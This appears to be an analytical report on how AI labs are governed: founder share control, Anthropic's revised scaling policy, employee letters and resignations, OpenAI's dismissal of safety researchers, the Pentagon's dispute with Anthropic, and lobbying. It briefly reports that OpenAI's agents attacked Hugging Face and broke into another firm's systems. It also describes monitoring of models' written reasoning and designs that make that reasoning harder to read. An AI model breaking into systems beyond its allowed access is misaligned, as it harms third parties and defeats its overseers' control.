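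The founders own about 240 million ordinary shares each. Lichtenberg also reports that 846.8 million shares make up about 5 per cent of the company, so the founders' combined stake is roughly:

7 × 240 million ÷ (846.8 million ÷ 0.05) ≈ 10%

If Anthropic's founders give away 80 per cent of their stake, as they have pledged, they will own about 2 per cent of the company and still hold a majority of the votes on most matters. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, although Anthropic depends on both for sales.

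| Lab | Who owns it | Who has the deciding votes | Who could dismiss its head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The Foundation, Microsoft, other investors and staff | The Foundation, when choosing directors | The company's board |
| Anthropic | Founders, staff, companies and the public | The trust for most directors, the founders for most other matters | The board, most of which the trust elects |
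| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with about half of its votes | Alphabet's executives |
| Meta's labs | Meta's shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg | The board, but Zuckerberg's votes choose it |
| xAI | SpaceX | Elon Musk, through shares with extra votes | SpaceX's board, but Musk's votes help to choose it |

Zuckerberg has about 60 per cent of Meta's votes with less than 15 per cent of its shares, according to the share-trading platform Webull. Hassabis has the weakest formal position of these leaders, because Alphabet can replace the head of DeepMind as it can the head of any other division.

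Founder control is common outside AI too. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. Investors accept shares with weak voting rights most readily from companies they already expect to do well, so these figures do not show that founders make better decisions when nobody can overrule them.

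### Claiming authority over the future

Altman and Amodei have also sought influence by writing about what AI will do for humanity. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares an essay by each from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman's has about 1,000 words and reads like a prophecy. Amodei's is ten times as long and more cautious in tone. Barkett nevertheless finds four habits of argument in both:

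- They disown the part of the prophet and then play it. Amodei dislikes leaders who talk as if they were bringing salvation, but goes on to predict a doubling of the human lifespan.
- They present AI as the next stage of history. Altman lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages and puts the Intelligence Age next, as if no company had decided to build it.
- They admit risks without changing their predictions. Altman grants that the story will not be "entirely positive" and returns at once to the benefits.
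- They make their companies seem necessary without discussing competitors, revenue or investors.

Barkett argues that two rivals with such different styles would not have written such similar essays unless their position encouraged it. A company building a powerful technology under few rules needs the public to see it as a steward and not just a seller. On this view, a different chief executive of OpenAI would have written much the same essay.

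Two essays are a small basis for that conclusion. Amodei was a research leader at OpenAI under Altman, so their shared background could explain the similarity just as well as their current jobs do. Barkett grants that imitation and market pressure may have contributed. The study does not compare the two men with a lab leader in a different position, and Barkett suggests studying Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI next. Barkett's reading is sometimes hard to disprove, because it counts an admission of risk as part of the strategy, and an essay without one would look even more like propaganda. Barkett responds by asking whether the admission narrows any later claim, which a reader can check. The study also does not measure whether either essay persuaded anyone.

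### Anthropic's promise to pause

Sun thinks leaders' personal beliefs matter a great deal because so few people build frontier models. The rival view is that competition forces every lab to do roughly the same things, whoever is in charge. Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is a good case for comparing the two views, since its founders had strong beliefs about safety and two of them ran the company.

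In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into levels by how much harm they could do and set safeguards for each level. The company promised to stop training more powerful models whenever the safeguards were not ready, regardless of what its rivals did. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It commits the company to publish safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it believes both that it is ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

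Anthropic mainly argued that a company that pauses alone merely lets less careful rivals set the pace of development. It also found that tests often could not determine whether a model had reached a dangerous level. Critics such as the Center for AI Safety, who think each retreat makes another more likely, could add that Anthropic already knew about its competitors when it made the promise in 2023.

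No court or regulator ordered the change, so in one sense the leaders decided. But they cited competition as their reason, and their commitments since then make stopping look very expensive. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure, which is nearly 13 years of revenue at Anthropic's rate in the first half of 2026. The figure comes from October, so it doesn't show what the company owed when it changed the policy. The founders did not yet have their special share, which protects them from shareholders who want more profit. It would not have helped much, because it doesn't protect them from a rival with a better model.

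Labs under similar pressure have sometimes acted differently. In 2022 Google kept LaMDA, a capable chatbot, from the general public, partly because false or offensive answers could damage its reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Google announced a chatbot of its own in February 2023. The pressure on the two companies was not quite the same, since Google also had a search business to protect, but the episode suggests that a leader can choose to delay a release and that a competitor can shorten the delay.

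Choices about customers have lasted longer. Sun points out that Anthropic refuses to sell to Chinese companies, at some cost, because Amodei does not want authoritarian governments to have frontier AI. Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's terms for using its models, while OpenAI reached an agreement. These refusals are hard to explain by competition alone, since a lab that cared only about winning would accept the revenue.

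According to Sun, a lab can keep such principles while it sells something that customers cannot easily get elsewhere. If so, a leader's beliefs matter most when the lab is ahead and least when it is trying to catch up. Anthropic's new condition for a delay follows the same reasoning, but it leaves the company to judge whether it is ahead, even though the leading labs keep some of their best models secret.

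## Open letters, resignations and dismissals: what researchers can make employers do

A lab's leaders need researchers to build the models, and those who dislike the leaders' plans can leave or protest. The economist Albert Hirschman described this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). An employer has more reason to listen to complaints (voice) if the people complaining could easily go elsewhere (exit). But if leaving is too easy, those who care most go first and nobody stays to complain. Loyalty keeps some of them there long enough to argue.

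Researchers' open letters and resignations carry more weight because their skills are scarce. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, repeats one technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, though the number has since grown. By contrast, most technology companies can fill most jobs from a pool of thousands. Researchers' power is still limited, according to the essay, because executives control the budgets and probably no single employee can stop a model's release.

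A simple calculation shows what such power might be worth. Suppose 50 researchers object to a plan, each has a 10 per cent chance of resigning over it, and each resignation would cost the lab $20 million in delays and recruitment. The expected cost of going ahead is:

50 × 0.1 × $20 million = $100 million

A lab that cared only about money would drop a plan worth less than that and keep one worth more. The numbers are invented, but by this reasoning researchers will probably win cheap concessions fairly often and expensive ones, such as a long delay to a new model, much less often.

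### Protests before 2026

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI under a programme called Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against it and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire, though it was small by the company's standards, and promised not to build AI for weapons. Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*.

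In 2020, Timnit Gebru, who later founded DAIR, co-led Google's AI ethics team. Google told her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for doing so and offered to discuss a leaving date if Google refused them. Google ended her employment immediately, calling it a resignation, while Gebru called it a dismissal. More than 2,000 colleagues signed a protest, but Google did not reverse its decision. A few months later, it dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell.

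In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI required departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or risk losing shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign, putting most of his family's wealth at risk. After the report, Altman said he was embarrassed, and OpenAI released former staff from the terms.

The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies not to use such agreements to silence criticism about risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and outside experts. They also wanted protection for people who go public after other channels fail. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it mostly covers illegal conduct, and many of the dangers they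 worried about didn't involve any.

### What the law protects

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has filled part of that gap since January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell anyone who uses it what they are doing about the report.

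The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act, but not a post on X, an interview or a document sent to an outside evaluator such as METR. The law may not cover an engineer who builds models but has no responsibility for risk, though general Californian law protects any employee who reports lawbreaking to the authorities.

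Other protections are narrower or depend on the employer. US federal law protects staff at listed companies who report fraud against shareholders, which might include a false safety claim in a company filing. The European Union's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI staff throughout the United States who report dangers, even when no law has been broken. American employers can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, so anyone who speaks outside the protected channels risks losing their job.

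### Two letters in 2026

In February 2026 employees of Google and OpenAI published the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided". Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the signatories wanted their own employers to refuse too. Axios counted more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI on the first evening. The organisers verified each signature but let signatories stay anonymous in public.

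The letter accused the Pentagon of setting the companies against one another, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". That is true if each company would refuse as long as it knew the others would too. But a company that mainly wants the contract may want it more once its rivals have refused. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon despite the letter.

The second letter had more signatories and was much less confrontational. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July, warns that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling how fast this research advances. These tools might include ways to check that a rival company or country has slowed down. The statement does not ask any company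 to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

A stored copy of the site lists 1,171 signatories, and the total passed 1,300 by September. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an early count by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures by the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn that day:

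| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The headcounts are rough. Anthropic reported 5,300 employees in a filing two months later, so the LinkedIn figure probably includes some people who don't work there. The Google figure is far below the company's total workforce and presumably covers only DeepMind, although signatories could list themselves as "Google". The signature counts soon rose, and Korbak, Wang and Balesni give the final number from OpenAI as 394 in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

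The percentages also understate support among researchers, because the headcounts include sales staff, lawyers and recruiters. If Anthropic had 2,000 researchers and engineers and they supplied all 546 signatures, more than a quarter of them would have signed. A protest can also succeed when only a small share of employees sign. Alphabet had about 85,000 employees in early 2018, and fewer than 5 per cent of them signed the Maven letter, but Google still gave up the contract.

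The names near the top of the list are a better reason to doubt that this was a revolt. They include Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and Meta's chief scientist. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Employees take little risk in signing something their chief executive has signed, and may feel pressure to sign it. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing, which could mean that its staff disagreed or that they lacked similar protection.

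The companies had little to lose, since the request was addressed to the government and would restrain their competitors too. Nate Soares, whose criticism Mowshowitz reprints, complained that the letter was "softpedaling" and that its vague wording hid how dangerous its signatories thought AI was. Mowshowitz replied that the vagueness was deliberate and had attracted people who would not have signed anything stronger.

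Some signatories had stronger views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that, to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the letter would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. The letter at least let researchers at competing labs see how many of their counterparts were worried, which would have been hard for any of them to learn alone.

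### Resignations and public warnings

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024), and then joined Anthropic. Leaving can be a mixed signal because, as in this case, it can remove a critic from one lab while giving a competitor a researcher. Leike also signed the 2026 letter, so he had not given up on influencing the industry.

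In February 2026 at least four prominent people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI left publicly within about a week, according to Tech Brew (2026). Their reasons varied, and two of them raised concerns that a single change of policy would probably not have resolved. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" and planned to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, objected to advertising in ChatGPT because users had told the chatbot so much about themselves.

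Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September attracted far more attention. He had spent three years working on methods for training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no competitor to be as careful.

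Two team leaders still at Anthropic then publicly agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that employees were more concerned the more senior they were. Coxon's departure therefore encouraged other people inside the company to speak, whereas Hirschman's theory might suggest that it would silence criticism there.

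Anthropic could tolerate these statements because they were close to what its leaders already said. Its founders have built its reputation on taking the danger seriously, and investors know it. A manager who publicly opposed a particular product launch would test that tolerance more. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that a senior figure at OpenAI also expressed doubt. Aidan Clark, one of its research vice-presidents, posted hours before Coxon about wondering for the first time whether things were moving too fast.

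David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major launches, left the company at the start of October after three and a half years. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, Robinson argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's objection that this method "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

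Robinson's background makes this criticism hard to dismiss as uninformed. According to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), Robinson oversaw the reports for 12 frontier models and led the drafting of OpenAI's current framework for handling dangerous ones. Robinson blamed the company's culture more than any particular rule. Outsiders cannot easily test that claim, and a new rule might not fix a cultural problem.

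Online critics quoted by 爱范儿 wanted everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. They suspected that people act on their principles only once they can afford to stop working. Wealth probably makes it easier to resign, but someone who leaves and still owns shares can lose money by criticising the company. Disclosure would help readers judge the person's motive, but not whether the warning is right.

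Many people leave for ordinary reasons. Several of OpenAI's top executives, including its chief operating officer and chief revenue officer, left within about a month in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributes those departures mainly to business strategy. Counting every departure would therefore greatly exaggerate protest, while counting only people who publish a letter would miss anyone who left unhappy without saying so publicly.

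Some evidence points to distress among those who stay. Coxon told the BBC that AI staff were "genuinely frightened", according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). In September the Financial Times reported anxiety and burnout among people who study AI's dangers. Several employees of the UK AI Security Institute had taken leave because of mental strain, according to a Korean account of the report, *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* (이, 2026). The institute has no product to sell, so commercial pressure cannot be the whole cause. But neither account measures how common such distress is or compares these workers with people in other demanding jobs.

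### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside investigator. Wang helped run a programme for setting out the evidence that a system is safe, and had coined the term "pacing", which the July letter used.

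OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of mishandling sensitive information. The company told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations of its policies, but did not describe the violations. In a statement reported in Chan (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

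The researchers gave separate explanations for losing their jobs. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected, verbally and without details, to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said the reason she heard was her access to an executive's email. According to Korbak and colleagues, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. Balesni believes that all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

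Balesni had been seeking an agreement between companies to keep their models monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitoring software can search it for signs of misbehaviour, but some new designs could make the reasoning harder to read. An article in The Information about such a technique in OpenAI's Astra model had caused alarm in September, and the three deny leaking it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has publicly called this kind of monitoring fragile, so the company's leaders did not dispute the danger.

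Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while the investigation was under way, so a researcher could have broken a rule in good faith. OpenAI may also know of violations that it cannot describe without revealing more secrets. According to 爱范儿, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, accepted that safety researchers should not be free to disclose technical secrets but said that the kind of information mattered. No court or independent investigator has examined the evidence.

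OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. According to Fast Company Middle East, it removed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly passing information to journalists, and Pavel Izmailov at the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to let researchers say fairly freely that AI may be catastrophic. Dismissals have been for sharing information, or allegedly doing so, and outsiders need information to check the warnings.

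The dismissals may most affect the staff who remain. The three wrote to OpenAI's safety committees that colleagues were now afraid to speak and had to guess which contacts with outsiders were allowed. They asked the company to publish clear rules and to keep the promise Altman made on 12 September that independent evaluators would have continuing access similar to an employee's. If OpenAI keeps that promise, it will be harder to argue that the dismissals were meant to shut METR out.

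### Whether researchers changed OpenAI's policies

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports employees' claims that they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company had backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. An OpenAI investor said that chief executives have to embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers.

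OpenAI had taken a different position in 2024, when it opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models. Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former employee, wrote that OpenAI's complaints about the bill did "not seem in good faith", according to Fortune (2024). Skilled researchers were already scarce then, so scarcity alone does not explain why the company changed its position two years later. Another difference is that hundreds of current employees had signed a letter about the danger by 2026, while the public objections in 2024 came from two people who had already left.

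OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had planned to give another $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation. He dropped the plan after some OpenAI researchers openly criticised the group. The decision was mostly his, no law required the donation, and the plan was easy to reverse, so employees had a better chance of influencing it than they would have had with a training run. The timing does not prove that their criticism was the reason, and Brockman may also have worried about voters or customers. The cancellation came too late to stop an earlier donation.

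The concession by OpenAI's president on political money was also inexpensive, since the sum is about 0.02 per cent of the $122 billion that the company raised in March. The *New York Times* reported the cancellation on 30 September. News of the three dismissals, in which the company took a hard line on control of its information, came the next day.

Explaining the change on state bills, an OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company debates policy internally, but that its positions depend on what it sees in its technology and how fast that technology is advancing. The attack on Hugging Face in July makes this plausible, because a company whose agents have broken into another firm's computers has good reason to accept audits, whatever its employees think. According to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated such incidents. But OpenAI began training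 a model more powerful than Astra on 28 August, so neither the incident nor the letter stopped it for long.

Executives may also have been responding to politicians. People close to the companies told Curi that some regulation now seemed inevitable and that companies would rather shape the rules than resist them all. Backing a bill at the last minute fits this account especially well, because by then a company can see that the bill is likely to pass, and its support earns goodwill without changing the result.

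Public opinion is the hardest of these causes to separate from the researchers' influence, because the researchers helped to change it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, report that attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post and grew further when chief executives called for a slowdown. If that attention made executives more cautious, Coxon influenced them by leaving rather than by threatening to leave. The safety incidents probably also had some of their effect through employees, since those who already feared losing control of AI had new evidence to show their managers.

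The people who credit the researchers have reasons to exaggerate their influence. Employees like to think that their arguments worked. A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, but someone frustrated by the company's changes of position may find it convenient to blame its staff. A White House official told her that OpenAI had been an incredible partner.

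A comparison between companies would be more convincing, but nobody has published one. xAI faces much the same public, regulators and news about AI incidents as OpenAI, but had no prominent signatories on the July letter. If xAI moved as far towards regulation as OpenAI did, staff pressure would look unnecessary. If it did not, the researchers' claim would be stronger, though Musk's control of xAI would be another possible reason for the difference.

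The evidence fits the idea that researchers win mostly when employers lose little by conceding. Google gave up a small contract, OpenAI dropped an embarrassing clause, and Brockman kept $25 million. Employees who wanted OpenAI to refuse the Pentagon's terms did not get their way. Researchers' bargaining power may also shrink as AI does more of the research.

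## Contracts, lobbying and security disputes: how companies and governments influence each other

Governments can put far more pressure on a lab than its employees can. They buy its models, write the laws it has to follow and decide which countries may have its chips. Companies also have leverage over governments, because officials need the technology and often need someone to explain it.

| Channel | How companies influence governments | How governments influence companies |
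| --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts | Officials come to depend on a company's model | The buyer sets terms and can threaten to stop buying |
| Lobbying and expert advice | Companies tell officials which problems and remedies matter | Officials choose whom to consult |
| Election money | Donors help or punish candidates | The winners decide which bills to pass |
| Staff exchange | Former officials bring contacts and inside knowledge | Former lab researchers give officials technical skill |
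| Export rules | Chip makers and labs argue over who may buy | Officials grant or refuse permission to sell |
| Law | Companies draft bills and go to court | Legislatures can require tests and reports |

Companies don't all want the same thing from governments. Nvidia lobbied to sell its chips to China, while Anthropic wanted tighter export controls. In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip there. In August it allowed the sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and in December President Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200 for 25 per cent.

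### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

The dispute began over a contract clause allowing "any lawful use" of AI. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon as Secretary of War, told officials to write the clause into the Pentagon's AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeals ruling. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days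 to accept the clause. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

On the 27th Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, and Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. Both announced their orders on social media without citing any legal authority, as Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) told their law firm's clients in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*. The government also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military.

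Hegseth signed a formal determination on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products "as soon as practical", and within 180 days. Allowing up to six months to remove a supposed threat to national security suggests that the Pentagon had come to depend on Claude.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It accepted wording that allowed all lawful uses, but said the contract still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Names Dan Driscoll to National Security Role, Reuters Reports* (2026) also mentions restrictions in the agreement. OpenAI therefore seems to have obtained limits similar to those Anthropic wanted, except that they relied more on existing law than on company policy. Google, which already supplied its Gemini models to the Pentagon's internal AI service, did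 not publicly join Anthropic's refusal, although many of its employees had urged it to.

Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief that the Pentagon had used two procurement laws. The company challenged the designations in two courts. A federal court in California suspended one designation on 26 March. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other but agreed to hear the case quickly.

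The judges in Washington were already divided at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box", while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach". *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reviewed the designation in June and kept it.

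The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. After reviewing the government's justification, the judge wrote that "the record is slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026).

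On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the view that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a security risk, partly because Anthropic could influence how its models behaved. It held that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two courts reached nearly opposite conclusions about the evidence in the same dispute, but both rulings can stand because they concern different laws.

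Thayer (2026) makes the best case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that commanders can't base plans on a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to punish the supplier. The worry about black boxes also applies equally to the models the Pentagon kept.

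Few outsiders supported the Pentagon in court. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists 15 outside briefs for Anthropic, including one from employees of OpenAI and Google and one from former military leaders. It lists one for the government, by Thayer. The technology trade group CCIA criticised the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), warning that it leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk.

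On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad intent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to reply that Congress required. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

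The lost contract was worth at most $200 million, about 1.2 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The ban on dealings between Anthropic and defence contractors was far more dangerous. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose marketplaces bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue, are all defence contractors, so a strictly enforced ban could have cost it roughly $8 billion in six months. The California court probably did more to protect Anthropic than the company's own bargaining power did.

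### How companies try to shape the rules

Companies spend much less on lobbying than on research, but far more than their critics do. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Meta reported $24.4 million, though that covers every subject it lobbies on. According to a count cited in Wei, Ezell and colleagues' *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 per cent of them. Of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials registered that year, 77 per cent were with industry.

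Lobbying figures measure how much companies try to influence policy, but not whether they succeed. To find out how companies gain influence, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, and four with think-tank staff in Europe. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

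| Channel | Interviews out of 17 |
| --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: private meetings, dinners, work through trade associations | 13 |
| Academic capture: paying for research that officials rely on | 10 |
| Information management: choosing what to disclose | 9 |
| Status: officials' deference to executives and engineers | 7 |
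| Media capture | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Information overload: sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 |

These numbers reflect which channels experts noticed, and an effective channel may be hard to notice. Most of the experts worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed the economist George Stigler's older theory that established firms seek strict rules to keep out newcomers. One dismissed it for AI because a competitor who can afford a billion-dollar training run can also afford to comply.

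Wei and colleagues count influence as capture only if it produces a policy that harms the public. Most of the experts they interviewed did not think this had happened in the United States. Capture would be difficult to prove, because the experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Someone who cares most about innovation and someone who cares most about fairness could reasonably disagree about whether the same law resulted from capture.

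On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Model evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

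Circulating a draft is a clear case of agenda-setting, since legislators who start from a company's text will spend their time amending it. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because they can comply with little effort while competitors have to match them. Anthropic already has outsiders test its models, so the draft fits that description fairly well. It isn't capture by Wei's definition, because Congress has not passed it. Anthropic could argue that a modest bill with a chance of becoming law protects people better than a strict bill with no chance. The leak probably reduced the company's influence by letting critics object before the wording was settled.

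OpenAI has a longer lobbying record. TIME reported that in 2022 the company told European officials that GPT-3, one of its early language models, should not by itself count as high-risk under the planned AI Act. The final law did not automatically treat general-purpose models as high-risk. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws, partly so that the United States could stay ahead of China. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

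In both cases OpenAI got much of what it wanted, but other companies had asked for similar things, and the Trump administration was already hostile to regulation. Drafts showing that officials adopted OpenAI's wording would be better evidence of its influence. OpenAI later supported some state bills, which shows that its position can change.

### What officials need to learn from companies

Wei and colleagues argue that some industry influence is desirable. Companies know how their models fail, what a proposed test would cost and which safeguards customers switch off. A rule written without that knowledge may be impossible to follow or easy to evade. The former staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on cybercrime. They gave Congress both helpful information and points that suited their employer, and legislators had to tell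 the two apart.

US agencies usually have to invite public comments on proposed rules, and these comments are one place to check what companies contribute. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected the comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. After removing duplicates and very short submissions, they used language models to extract and classify the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664 comments.

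In comments of the same length, businesses cited significantly less research and law than universities, government bodies and civil society groups did. This counts against the theory, raised by only one of Wei's experts, that companies win by overwhelming officials with technical material. But a company that withholds its most useful information would also cite less, and experts in nine of the interviews had identified selective disclosure as a problem.

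Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone do little to bring about regulatory capture. They did not study private meetings, and a comment can matter to an agency without changing the rule. They cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may mention a comment mainly to defend themselves in court.

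### Government institutes and the people who move between sides

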